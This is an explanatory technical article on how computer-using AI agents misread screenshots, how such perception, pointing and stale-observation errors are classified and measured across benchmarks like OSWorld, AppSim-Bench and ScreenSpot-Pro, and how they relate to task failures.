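# Screen-reading errors in computer-using agents: how they are measured, how they lead to wrong actions, and how they can be caught

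## How a computer-using agent sees and acts, and what reliability means for it

A computer-using agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface by viewing screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It is built on a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer such models to developers, who use them to enter data, test websites or do research across many sites. The agent gets most of its information about the software from the screenshots, and it sometimes misreads them. It may mistake a greyed-out button for an active one, or an 8 for a 3. A screen-reading error is any mismatch between what the screen shows and what the agent takes it to show.

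In a conversation, a mistake like that usually affects only the text, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of the field, that in live software it can delete a file or leak a secret.

### From screenshot to click and back

The model acts on the computer only through the developer's application. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes a loop in which the application captures the screen, sends the picture to the model, carries out whatever action the model requests and returns the result. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting actions or the application reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Google documents essentially the same loop.

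In a practice task from OpenAI's developer guide, a user wants a visitor badge for Mira. The web page has a text field for a name, a button labeled "Create badge", and an empty line where the page later prints a confirmation. Suppose an agent does this task from screenshots of an ordinary 1920 by 1080 pixel display.

The application first captures the screen, and this capture may be incomplete. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) mentions dropdown menus that belong to the operating system and never appear in a picture of the browser page. The agent then seems to be failing at the task, but the menu it needs is missing from its input.

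Next the application shrinks the screenshot, because models accept images only up to a certain size. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives two limits for the company's standard tier: neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and a grid laid over the image may have at most 1,568 squares, each 28 pixels wide. A 1920 by 1080 screenshot needs 69 × 39 = 2,691 squares, so the largest version that fits with the same proportions is 1456 by 819. Shrinking affects small elements most. Anthropic calculates that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display comes out about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 image. To compensate, the company gives its models a zoom action that fetches one region of the screen at full resolution.

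Next, the model interprets its input. It must find the field and the button, distinguish them from nearby elements, and notice whether somebody has already typed a name. At this step it can make a misreading in the everyday sense, such as reading "Mira" as "Mina" or mistaking an unrelated button for the right one.

The model then chooses an action and, for a click, states a position. Say it requests a click on "Create badge" at (910, 455). Those numbers refer to the shrunken picture, so the application has to convert them:

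x on screen = 910 × 1920 / 1456 = 1200

y on screen = 455 × 1080 / 819 = 600

If the developer forgets this step, the click lands at (910, 455) on the real display, 290 pixels too far left and 145 too high, and all other clicks are off in the same direction. A less obvious mistake is to assume that the image shrank to 1568 by 882, as the limit on side length alone would suggest, which puts the click about 86 pixels left of its target. Google's models don't depend on image size because they place every point on a 1000 by 1000 grid, where the same button is at roughly (625, 556), but the application still has to scale the coordinates to the width and height of the screen. A click can therefore land in the wrong place even when the model read the screen correctly. Anthropic advises developers to draw the predicted clicks on the source screenshots to find out whether the model or the scaling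 is at fault.

The application executes the click and reports little back. In Anthropic's scheme a short "OK" is enough, and it confirms only that the mouse clicked somewhere. This matters more when the model sends several actions at once, such as clicking the field, typing "Mira", clicking the button and taking a screenshot, because the typed text goes to whatever element the first click selected. Anthropic tells developers to stop such a batch at the first action that fails, but a click on blank space doesn't count as a failure, so the rest of the batch still runs. The page may also have changed since the screenshot.

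Finally, the agent takes a new screenshot, and the model judges whether it contains "Badge ready: Mira". The model can get this wrong too, or skip the check entirely. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking, and suggests instructing it to evaluate a new screenshot after every step. Anthropic's sample code also waits half a second after a click so that the interface can update, because a screenshot taken before the page redraws looks the same as one taken after a click that did nothing.

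### What a screenshot leaves out

Even a flawless reader of screenshots would not know everything about the computer. Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, write the state of a desktop at time t as

s(t) = (v, h, p, r, c)

where v is what the interface visibly shows, h is hidden application state such as the clipboard or the current selection, p is what the disk holds, r is the condition of running processes, and c is the context of the task, including any corrections from the user. A screenshot is a rendering of s(t), and two quite different states can render to nearly the same picture. Their example is a document before and after saving, where the only visible difference may be one character in the title bar.

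Operating systems and browsers keep a second description of the screen, the accessibility tree, which is a structured list of the controls with their labels and states. It exists for assistive software, such as the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. An agent can use it to read a button's name as text instead of deciphering it from an image, and to select the button directly instead of aiming at a point. Web pages have a related structure, the document object model (DOM), which lists every element of the page.

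OpenAI's own version of the badge task works this way. A short program gives the model the text of the page and a list with two entries, a textbox called "Name" and a button called "Create badge", and the model picks an entry. The list also shows the method's limits, since it gives the field's role and label but not its current contents. Chen and colleagues note more generally that relevant state can be hidden, late or out of date in these structured sources as well as in screenshots. Many agents therefore use both structured sources and screenshots, while many others rely on pixels alone.

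### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, but when the badge does not appear, people tend to say only that the agent "made an error". Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie and two co-authors set out the standard vocabulary in a 2004 paper on dependable computing, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI agents. A fault is the cause, or candidate cause, of an error. An error is a deviation in the system's state. A failure is a violation of the task's specification.

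In their account, the specification has four parts: the required outcome, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. OpenAI's badge script specifies most of these. The page must end up with "Badge ready: Mira", the agent may type only that name and press only that button, and its budget is six steps.

Now suppose there is a second button, "Clear form", next to "Create badge". The fault is that the screenshot is small and the two labels blur together. The agent mistakes the left-hand button, "Clear form", for "Create badge", and this wrong entry in its working picture of the screen is the error. When the agent clicks that button, the field goes blank.

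There is still no failure. If the agent looks again, sees an empty field and no confirmation, and starts over with the other button, Mira gets her badge and the error has added two or three steps. But many web forms clear themselves after a successful submission, so the agent may well take the empty field as a sign of success and report that the badge is ready. That is a failure, and it took a second misreading. If the neighbouring button had deleted every badge on file, the first click would have been a failure by itself, because it would have broken a condition that no later step could repair. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction between a malformed command that the agent recovers from and an unauthorised disclosure, which is a safety failure whatever the final answer is.

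The labels "fault", "error" and "failure" depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. To an engineer who works only on the vision model, the misread button is a failure of that model, and the shrunken image is the fault that caused it. To someone studying the whole agent, the misreading is an error inside the agent. Both descriptions are correct under the classical scheme, which counts the failure of a part as a fault in the larger system that contains it.

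### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most evaluations run an agent once on each of many tasks and report the average success rate. That average doesn't show how consistently the agent completes a given task, which matters to anyone who depends on it. For example, suppose two agents both average 80% on the same ten tasks. Agent A always completes eight of them and never completes the other two, while agent B has an 80% chance of completing each task on every attempt.

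Two further measures separate them. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used in a 2024 paper on customer-service agents, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, independently on each attempt, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass^k = p^k

and the benchmark figure is the average of these over all tasks. With five attempts the two agents look like this:

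| | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate Pass^2 and Pass@2 from a handful of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, those runs form ten possible pairs. Six of the pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of Pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of Pass@2 is 100%.

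Pass@k suits work where bad attempts can be identified and discarded, as when a programmer tests several versions of a piece of code. It overstates the reliability of an agent that files forms, because a later correct attempt doesn't undo a wrong submission. Pass^k is more useful to someone who needs the same form filed every Monday. Agent A is also easier to use, because its owner can learn which two tasks not to give it.

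*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) derives four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. One of them is repeatability, which the paper calls consistency. Part of consistency is an outcome score, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's probability of succeeding at a task. Agent A scores a perfect 1 and agent B scores 0.36. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, because the score is meant to measure reliability separately from ability.

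Rabanser and colleagues' second dimension, robustness, compares an agent's success under altered conditions with its success under normal ones. They injected tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. A comparable test for an agent that reads screens would change the colour theme or display resolution. Predictability is whether a user can tell from the agent's stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Safety is 1 − (rate of constraint violations × average severity). They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because a rare catastrophe would barely change an average.

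They tested 15 models, released over roughly two years, with five runs per task, and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy. But agents don't operate software from screenshots in either of the two benchmarks. In one, they answer research questions using browsing, file and code tools, and in the other they handle simulated customer service. The four dimensions also apply to screen-reading agents, but the results from these benchmarks may not hold for them.

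### How well agents do now

The usual benchmark for desktop agents is OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a live Linux desktop, where a program checks the end state to decide whether the agent succeeded. Scores have risen very fast. Pillai and colleagues report that people scored 72.36% and the best model 12.24% in the original evaluation, and that by July 2026 the leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, the current edition. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table from August, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, at 90.2%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% without the accessibility tree.

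The human figure comes from the first version of the benchmark, so the comparison is loose. Claude Fable 5's score also comes from a single run, which is not enough to calculate Pass^k. An agent of type A, type B, or anything in between could have scored 86%.

Longer tasks are much harder for agents. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and an agent about 318 tool calls. Its results include two easily confused scores, one for tasks completed in full and one that gives partial credit.

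| System on OSWorld 2.0 | Completed in full | Partial credit | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best configuration at release, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's own evaluation |
| Simular Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The two later rows come from a tracker run by the company Steel.dev and should be read with some caution. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official table had not changed since June 25, so the newer results are the developers' own, obtained under different conditions. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task, which is also a partial-credit score. The full-completion rate has probably risen since June, but it is unclear by how much under the original test conditions. Even by Anthropic's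 figures, the agent did not fully complete more than half of the tasks.

None of these scores measures how often the agents misread the screen. Pillai and colleagues point out that a run may fail because of the model's visual reasoning, the way the agent manages its history, or unpredictable desktop behavior. An agent can also misread a screen and still succeed if the mistake doesn't affect a decision.

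## What counts as a screen-reading error, and how many failures begin with one

Researchers estimate how often misreadings lead to failure by reviewing records of failed runs and assigning causes, and their estimates differ widely. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, had a model label the failures and found a misreading in about nine out of ten failed desktop tasks. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AppSim-Bench*, checked 62 failed runs by hand, step by step, and found only one misreading. The two groups tested different agents on different tasks, and they also meant different things by a misreading.

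### Four kinds of error

A pointing error occurs when the agent chooses the right element but gives coordinates that miss it. Researchers usually call this a grounding error, because grounding is the step that turns a description of an element into its position on the screen. In the badge task, the model chooses "Create badge" but clicks the blank strip below it.

A state misreading is a mistake about text, a value or the condition of a control on a single screen, such as reading "Mira" as "Mina".

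A change misreading is a mistake about what changed from one screen to the next, most often about whether the last action worked. For example, the agent clicks "Create badge", the page doesn't change, and the agent concludes that the badge is ready.

A stale observation is a screenshot that the agent read correctly but no longer matches the screen by the time the agent acts. For example, a banner may load at the top of the page and push a button down, so the click hits whatever took the button's place.

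Each kind calls for a different comparison:

| Kind of error | What an investigator has to compare |
|---|---|
| Pointing error | The element the agent meant and the element under the click |
| State misreading | The agent's account of one screenshot and the screenshot itself |
| Change misreading | The agent's account of what its action did and the screens before and after |
| Stale observation | The screenshot the agent used and the live screen at the moment of the click |

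A log that holds only the agent's own screenshots is enough to identify state misreadings, but not to confirm a stale observation, because it doesn't show what was on the screen when the agent acted.

An agent can also read the screen correctly and still click the wrong thing, because it may have a wrong plan or not know where a command is. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an agent had to create a folder, which required a command that was not visible on the screen. It pressed Ctrl+Shift+B, which only shows or hides the bookmarks bar. The software around the model may also cause a wrong click by giving the model false information or sending the click to the wrong place.

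Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HalluClear*, offer a way to separate the agent's own errors from those that its situation forced on it. They call an action a hallucination if the agent preferred it to a clearly better one that it could have chosen with the information it had. Formally, action a is a hallucination in situation s if

π(a | s) > π(a* | s) and Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a) > δ

Here s contains only the information the agent has been given, a* is the best action given that information, and π is the probability the agent assigns to an action. Q is the expected outcome if the agent takes the action and then acts as well as its information allows, and δ is a tolerance for small differences. Nobody can compute the best action for a real application, so Jin and colleagues use human experts who see only what the agent saw.

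In practice, the test is whether a careful person with exactly the same pictures and text would have made the same mistake. Such a person would have read "Mira" and clicked the button, not the blank strip. A stale observation is harder to classify, because a person with only the old screenshot would have clicked the same spot. It still counts as a screen-reading error, because the agent acted on a false belief about the screen and could have corrected it by looking again.

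### Hard cases

Suppose an agent tries to save a file, the save fails, and the agent carries on as if the file were safe. If the next screenshot shows an error box and the agent concludes that the save worked, that is a change misreading. If the agent never looked at the next screenshot, the error was its decision not to check. The fault can also lie in the software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser agent that declared a file-saving task done although it had written no file, and traces the failure to a missing check in the agent's tools.

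Choi and colleagues classify "assuming a failed action succeeded" as a cognitive failure, their category for wrong plans and decisions. But their category for misread screens includes wrongly inferring that a form, a filter or a sort order has already changed. An error about whether something on the screen changed can therefore be counted in either category, or in both.

Clicking the cell next to the right one in a spreadsheet is harder to classify, because three different errors can produce the same click. Choi and colleagues show an agent that entered a formula in the column "Total Hours" instead of "Total Earned", which they count as a misread screen. It would have been a pointing error if the agent had aimed at the right column and missed, and a wrong plan if it had believed the formula belonged under hours. Because only the agent's intention separates the three, Choi and colleagues allow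 the label "grounding error" only when the agent's written reasoning names the correct target. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the agent having accurately written down what it was aiming at.

Overlooking a visible warning is also a state misreading, since the agent takes the screen to contain no warning. This is difficult to prove, however. An agent that mentions the warning and continues has decided to proceed, but an agent that doesn't mention it may have missed it or may have thought it unimportant. Existing schemes are better at catching false statements than omissions. Jin and colleagues have a category for elements that the agent invents but none specifically for elements that it overlooks, and the judge in Choi and colleagues' study needs evidence that what the agent believes is on the screen differs from what is there.

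If the warning is further down the page, the agent has failed to look rather than misread. Feng and colleagues describe a task like this in a simulated Amazon app, where the agent must add up the three most expensive items in a long shopping cart. The correct total is $3,118.98. No agent got it, and a typical wrong answer was $2,868.98. They also print another run from the same app, with a cart whose prices fit both totals. Its three most expensive items are a phone at $1,369.99, a laptop at $1,099.00 and a vacuum cleaner at $649.99. Headphones at $399.99 come into view one scroll before the vacuum cleaner, and an agent that stops there and adds up the three most expensive items it has seen gets $2,868.98.

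Feng and colleagues attribute all the low totals to agents deciding before they had seen the whole list. Two other common answers, $1,848.98 and $1,698.98, fit that explanation less well. At that cart's prices, three items add up to either figure only if the agent leaves out the phone, which is at the top of the list. An agent that leaves out an item it has already had on screen has either overlooked or forgotten it, and the total isn't enough to tell which.

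A wrongly reported screen size is the clearest case of a defect outside the model. Shao and colleagues found that a tool in the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer always reports a display of 1920 by 1080, whatever the real size is. On a 1280 by 720 display, a model that used this figure would place a button at (1200, 600) when it is at (800, 400). A careful person with the same information would make the same mistake, so a model that read screens more accurately would not fix it.

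Defects and misreadings can also follow one another. Another agent in Shao and colleagues' collection, UI-TARS-desktop, keeps a small transparent status window on top of the desktop. When it tried to send a WhatsApp message, the operating system delivered the click to that window instead of the send button underneath. The model had not misread the screen. If it then looked at the unsent message and concluded that the message had been sent, that would be a change misreading.

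### A model as judge: misreadings in most failures

Choi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three benchmarks: 316 OSWorld tasks, a random sample of 50 web tasks from WebForge, and AgentNetBench, where the agent sees recorded screens and has to give the next action. A judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the logs to assign each failure to one or more of four categories: cognitive failure, misread screen, hidden operation and pointing error.

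On OSWorld, the judge found misread screens in 73.1% of tasks and pointing errors in 27.5%. On WebForge, it found pointing errors in 70.0% of tasks, which Choi and colleagues attribute to pages crowded with small click targets. On AgentNetBench, the most common label was a misread screen, applied to 45.1% of individual actions.

These are percentages of all tasks, including the ones the agent completed. GPT-5.4-mini completed only 18.3% of the OSWorld tasks, so 73.1% of all tasks comes to about 89% of the failed ones. The paper's text calls hidden operations the dominant failure on OSWorld, at 67.1%, but its figures are higher for misread screens (73.1%) and cognitive failure (82.6%). The cognitive failure figure slightly exceeds the share of tasks that the agent failed (81.7%), perhaps because the judge also labelled tasks with partial credit. In effect, nearly every failure had the label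 "cognitive failure", whatever other labels it had.

The four OSWorld percentages add up to 250, and roughly 82 of every hundred tasks failed, so an average failure had about three of the four labels. For example, one agent had to stream a video in the media player VLC. It reached the right dialog, missed the Play button, and then assumed that it had finished. Under the paper's definitions, the miss is a pointing error and the assumption is a cognitive failure, and both contributed to the failed task.

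Choi and colleagues' main interest was memory, meaning pictures from earlier runs that the agent can consult. They tested three versions on the same OSWorld tasks:

| Memory | Tasks completed | Cognitive failure | Misread screen | Hidden operation | Pointing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 82.6% | 73.1% | 67.1% | 27.5% |
| Full screenshots | 20.4% | 75.0% | 69.6% | 78.8% | 36.1% |
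| Cropped screenshots | 25.8% | 72.4% | 68.3% | 60.3% | 32.1% |
| Crops, narrower search and recovery examples | 27.2% | 67.1% | 32.3% | 52.5% | 22.5% |

Between the last two rows, the share of tasks with a misread screen fell by more than half, from 68.3% to 32.3%, but the success rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points, which is four or five tasks. If misreadings had been the main cause of failure, removing so many of them should have made far more tasks succeed. Either most of them weren't what made the tasks fail, or the judge's labels are unreliable. Choi and colleagues don't report checking those labels against human ones. The final version also has a detector that looks for the same failure categories during the run and blocks suspicious actions, so it may have removed the visible signs of a misreading without helping the agent complete the task.

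### People as judges: one misreading in 1,287 steps

Feng and colleagues built AppSim-Bench from 17 simulated phone apps, whose contents they control, and tested 19 agents on 557 tasks. The best agent completed about half. To find out why agents failed at tasks involving numbers, they compared each value an agent read with the value on the screen. They did this by hand because, they argue, a model prone to misreading cannot reliably decide whether another model misread.

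Feng and colleagues checked for errors by hand, which limited them to a single app, a simulation of the Chinese shopping app JD. They chose it because it displays more prices, discounts, quantities and ratings than the other apps, which should make reading errors more likely. Three models attempted its 27 numerical tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 failed 17 of them, GPT-5 failed 20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 25. In the 1,287 steps of those 62 failed runs, Feng and colleagues found one error of perception or extraction, made by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attribute nearly all the failures to reasoning errors, such as comparing or adding the numbers incorrectly.

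Besides the plain screenshot, however, each agent received a copy with numbered boxes around some of the elements and a text list describing them. The agent tapped an element by giving its box number. This rules out most pointing errors and lets the agent get at least some of its information from text. The audit is good evidence that these models rarely misread prices with this help, but it has little bearing on whether an agent can find a 5-pixel checkbox in a shrunken screenshot.

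It also largely omits change misreadings. Across all 19 agents, 2,036 runs reached the 50-step limit, and 83% of those contained the same action at least three times in a row. Some of these repetitions are legitimate, as when an agent scrolls down a long page, and Feng and colleagues warn against treating them as a count of loops. But an agent that keeps tapping a button that does nothing may be misjudging the result of each tap, even if it reads text such as prices correctly.

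### Defects in the software around the model

Shao and colleagues studied the tools that connect the model to the screen, which take screenshots, list the elements, carry out clicks and report back. From about 2,000 issue reports for 40 open-source agents, they picked out 208 candidates and confirmed 99 defects, some from the developers' fixes and others by reproducing the fault. They then looked for the same mistakes in the other agents and reproduced them, which brought the total to 335 failures.

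Of these, 88 (26.3%) arose while the agent was observing the screen. They follow three patterns. In the first, the software accepts something that does not exist, as when the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with 66 elements. In the second, it assigns the wrong position to the right target. UI-TARS-desktop, for example, rounded coordinates differently in its JavaScript and Python code. In the third, information is missing. The web agent SeeAct had no information that a table continued to the right, so it repeatedly concluded that the column it needed was not there and gave up.

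Shao and colleagues classify stale observations separately, under feedback. The agent framework cua reported that a keystroke had succeeded before the operating system finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot still showed the old state. Their averages imply that this timing problem accounts for about 11 of the 335 failures.

The 26.3% is a share of defects found in software, and each defect counts once per application, whether it occurs every day or once a year. Shao and colleagues also searched specifically for faults in the tools, so their collection is little help in estimating how often models misread good screenshots. It does show that a record such as "the agent thought the file was saved" may describe a correct reading of bad information. Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behavior without a crash or error that would have stopped the run, and an investigator who sees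 only the agent's log could easily blame the model for some of them.

### Why the counts differ so much

Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups' definitions of misreading hardly overlap. Choi and colleagues' category of misread screens mainly covers cases where a dialog, selection or page is not in the state the agent believes it is in. Their instructions to the judge list "wrong extraction" under cognitive failure, so a misread price could be counted there instead. Feng and colleagues count a misread price as a perception error.

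The two studies also count errors in different units. Choi and colleagues label a whole OSWorld task if a misreading contributed to its failure, while Feng and colleagues report errors per step. A low rate per step can become a high rate per task. An agent that misreads 5% of its screens, independently each time, would misread at least one in 64% of its 20-step runs (1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64). But the difference in units does not fully explain the difference in results, because at one error in 1,287 steps, fewer than 2% of 20-step runs would contain a misreading.

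Allowing several labels per failure raises the figures further. If the judge had been limited to one label, it would have had to choose between misreading and cognitive failure in almost all of the OSWorld cases, and the two percentages could not both have stayed above 70%. But using a single label is also a problem, because someone must decide whether the real cause was the missed Play button or the false belief that the video was playing.

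Jin and colleagues measured how much an agent's measured error rate depends on which model judges its answers. They divide errors into four types of perception error (the state of the whole screen, the existence of an element, its properties, its relation to other elements) and four types of reasoning error (ignoring an instruction, contradicting the context, faulty logic, false facts). Experts labelled a set of examples, and three models then labelled the same examples. Gemini 3 chose a label that the experts had also given in 81.4% of cases, Seed 1.8 in 68.8% and Qwen3-VL in 60.0%. The three models then judged the same answers from an agent called GUI-Owl-7B and put its error rate at 54.5%, 39.0% and 41.8% respectively. For another agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, their estimates were within about a point of each other. The choice of judge can therefore shift a result by 15 points or hardly at all,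 and the size of the shift can't be known in advance.

Jin and colleagues also found that different models make different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, often got the relations between elements wrong. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained specifically to operate interfaces, made fewer perception errors but more reasoning errors, particularly by ignoring instructions. The absolute error rates don't apply to everyday use, because Jin and colleagues deliberately chose situations in which agents tend to go wrong.

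The rate of pointing errors also depends on the task. With the same model and judge, Choi and colleagues found them in 27.5% of tasks on OSWorld and 70.0% on WebForge. GPT-5.4-mini is also a weak agent by current standards. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on long tasks across six platforms, using only screenshots. The best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 68.5% of the tasks, compared with 77.3% for people. An agent this capable may fail for quite different reasons than one that fails four tasks in five.

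### Is perception the bottleneck?

Figures like 73.1% seem to support a simple conclusion, namely that perception is the bottleneck and the way to make agents reliable is to make them read better. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. Most failed runs contain a misreading.
2. The misreading leads to the wrong action and doesn't merely accompany it.
3. The agent would have completed the task if it had read the screen correctly.
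4. Correct readings would rescue more tasks than any other improvement, such as better plans.

Whether most failed runs contain a misreading depends on the agent and on how a misreading is defined. Choi and colleagues' results support the claim that most do for a small model that works from desktop screenshots. Feng and colleagues' results contradict it for larger models that also receive text, at least if a misreading means a wrong value.

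There is little evidence that the misreadings lead to the wrong actions. Choi and colleagues call the categories in their results table root causes, but their labels don't show the order in which the errors happened. In one run, the agent might misread a dialog at step 3 and go wrong as a result. In another, a bad plan might take the agent to an unfamiliar page at step 3, which it then misreads at step 10. Both runs get the same labels, although a better plan would have prevented the misreading in the second.

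It is even less certain that reading the screen correctly would have saved the task. The closest test in the paper is the memory experiment, where misread-screen labels fell by 36 percentage points but the success rate rose by only 1.4 points. An agent that reads everything correctly after the change can still fail because of another error, which is likely when the average failure has three labels.

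The comparison with other improvements requires somebody to try them. Jin and colleagues' tests include one that bears on plans. They gave three agents recorded phone tasks from two datasets and checked each action against the recorded one. In one condition the agent knew only the overall goal, and in the other it also had a written instruction for the current step. For the agents before any extra training, the shares of correct actions were:

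| Agent | AndroidControl, goal only | AndroidControl, with instruction | GUI-Odyssey, goal only | GUI-Odyssey, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.2% | 60.9% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 57.2% | 72.7% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.0% | 66.9% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

Telling the agents what to do next raised their scores by 13 to 22 points, so planning was a substantial part of the problem. But even with the right instruction, they still got 24% to 39% of the actions wrong. The reasons probably include misreadings, pointing errors, ignored instructions, and valid actions that were marked wrong because they differed from the recording. These are small models, and the split may be different for larger ones.

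Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *GUITAR*, study where failures occur instead of why. They group screens by their role in a task, so that two different-looking checkout pages count as one state. For eight agents on three phone apps and three websites, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures. Zhang and colleagues then gave the agents sub-goals at the states where they usually failed. The success rate at those states doubled from 18.0% to 36.1%, and overall success rose by 2.8 points, or 1.9 points when they tested on runs that they had not used to find those states. The sub-goals contained no corrected reading of the screen, so better guidance alone repaired a good number of failures, though nearly two thirds of the attempts at those states still failed.

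### Replacing the agent's reading with the truth

The direct test of the bottleneck argument is to run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with its own reading of the screen and once with a correct description of the screen at every step. The difference between the two success rates is the net share of tasks that fail because of misreadings. If success rose from 60% to 70%, correct readings would have prevented a net 10 failures per 100 tasks, a quarter of the original 40, even if all 40 contained a misreading.

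Such an experiment could also separate the kinds of error. Giving the agent a correct description of each screen would remove state misreadings, and giving it a correct list of what changed after each action would remove change misreadings. Letting the agent name an element while the software clicks its center would remove pointing errors, and freezing the screen until the agent has acted would prevent stale observations. If the researchers also supplied a correct plan in half the runs, they could see whether reading and planning have to improve together.

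The description must contain only what is visible. Accessibility trees often include the names of unlabelled icons or items further down the page, and an agent that did better with these details would have gained new information as well as a correct reading. Extra text can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues gave their guidance at every state instead of only at the difficult ones, the average success rate fell by 3.2 points. A fair comparison would therefore give the other group a text of similar length, such as the agent's own description of the screen. Each task would also need several attempts under each condition, because agents vary from run to run.

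Much of what is needed to measure screen-reading errors already exists. Shen and colleagues' OS-Omni can give an agent screenshots, the accessibility tree or both, but they caution that the tree is incomplete or missing in some applications. Of the 300 tasks, 180 use 18 applications that Shen and colleagues wrote themselves, so the true contents of those screens are in principle available without the tree.

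Feng and colleagues' benchmark already does part of this. Most of its agents had a text list of elements beside the screenshot, and the best of them still failed half the tasks, so access to the text was clearly not enough. The benchmark doesn't show how much the list helped, because it had no matching runs without one.

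## Errors in pointing to the right place on the screen

Researchers measure how well a model points by giving it one screenshot and one instruction, such as "click 'Create badge'", and asking for a point on the screen. The answer counts as correct if the point falls inside a box that marks the target. The percentage of correct answers is the model's point-in-box accuracy, which is what most published grounding scores measure.

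A model can fail an item on the test because it chose the wrong element or because it chose the right one but pointed to the wrong place, and the score doesn't separate the two.

### Hits, misses and distance

Suppose the "Create badge" button is 120 pixels wide and 40 high, with its center at (1200, 600). Its box runs from 1140 to 1260 across and from 580 to 620 down. A click at (1250, 600) counts as a hit because it is inside the box, even though it is 50 pixels from the center. A click at (1200, 625) is only 25 pixels from the center, but it falls below the box and counts as a miss. Some models return a box instead of a point, and for these *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the center of the returned box.

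Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* that real interfaces typically accept clicks slightly outside the visible element, so some clicks recorded as misses would have worked.

A count of hits doesn't show how far off the misses were. For that, Kumar and colleagues divide the distance from the target's center by the size of the target:

d = ‖c − c*‖ / √(w × h)

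Here c is the click, c* is the center of the target's box, and w and h are its width and height. For the badge button, √(120 × 40) is about 69 pixels, so a click 80 pixels from the center has d ≈ 1.15. A click 80 pixels from the center of a checkbox 16 pixels square has d = 5. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) divides by the diagonal of the box instead, which gives 0.63 for the miss at the badge button, so distances from the two papers are not comparable.

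Neither version measures how much harm a miss does. Suppose the "Clear form" button is to the left of "Create badge" and runs from x = 1010 to x = 1130. A click 80 pixels too far right, at (1280, 600), lands on blank page and does nothing. A click 80 pixels too far left, at (1120, 600), lands on "Clear form" and erases Mira's name. Both clicks have the same pixel distance and scaled distance, and each counts as one miss.

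### Four benchmarks and their best scores

Most of the figures come from four collections of screenshots. *FocusUI* (2026), a paper on a grounding model, reports the item counts and average screenshot sizes below.

| Benchmark | Items | Average screenshot | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1,272 | 1725 × 1657 | Phone, desktop and web screens |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 1,581 | 3267 × 1727 | Professional desktop software |
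| OSWorld-G | 564 | 1696 × 955 | Desktop screens from OSWorld |
| UI-Vision | 5,790 | 1851 × 1034 | 83 desktop applications |

ScreenSpot was the first benchmark made specifically to test whether models point to the right place on the screen. A corrected edition, ScreenSpot-v2, fixes annotation errors and ambiguous instructions, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025). Li and colleagues consider the original too easy, partly because many of its images show only a cropped part of the screen.

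ScreenSpot-Pro uses screenshots captured during normal work by people with at least five years' experience of programs such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB. Most of the displays were larger than 1920 by 1080 pixels, and when someone used two monitors, the image spans both. The average target covers 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a screenshot of average size, 0.07% is a square about 63 pixels on each side.

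OSWorld-G tests text matching, element recognition, layout understanding and fine manipulation, and it includes items where the correct response is to refuse. UI-Vision's grounding task uses three kinds of instruction, which *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) lists as basic, functional and spatial. A functional instruction describes what an element does, and a spatial one describes where it is.

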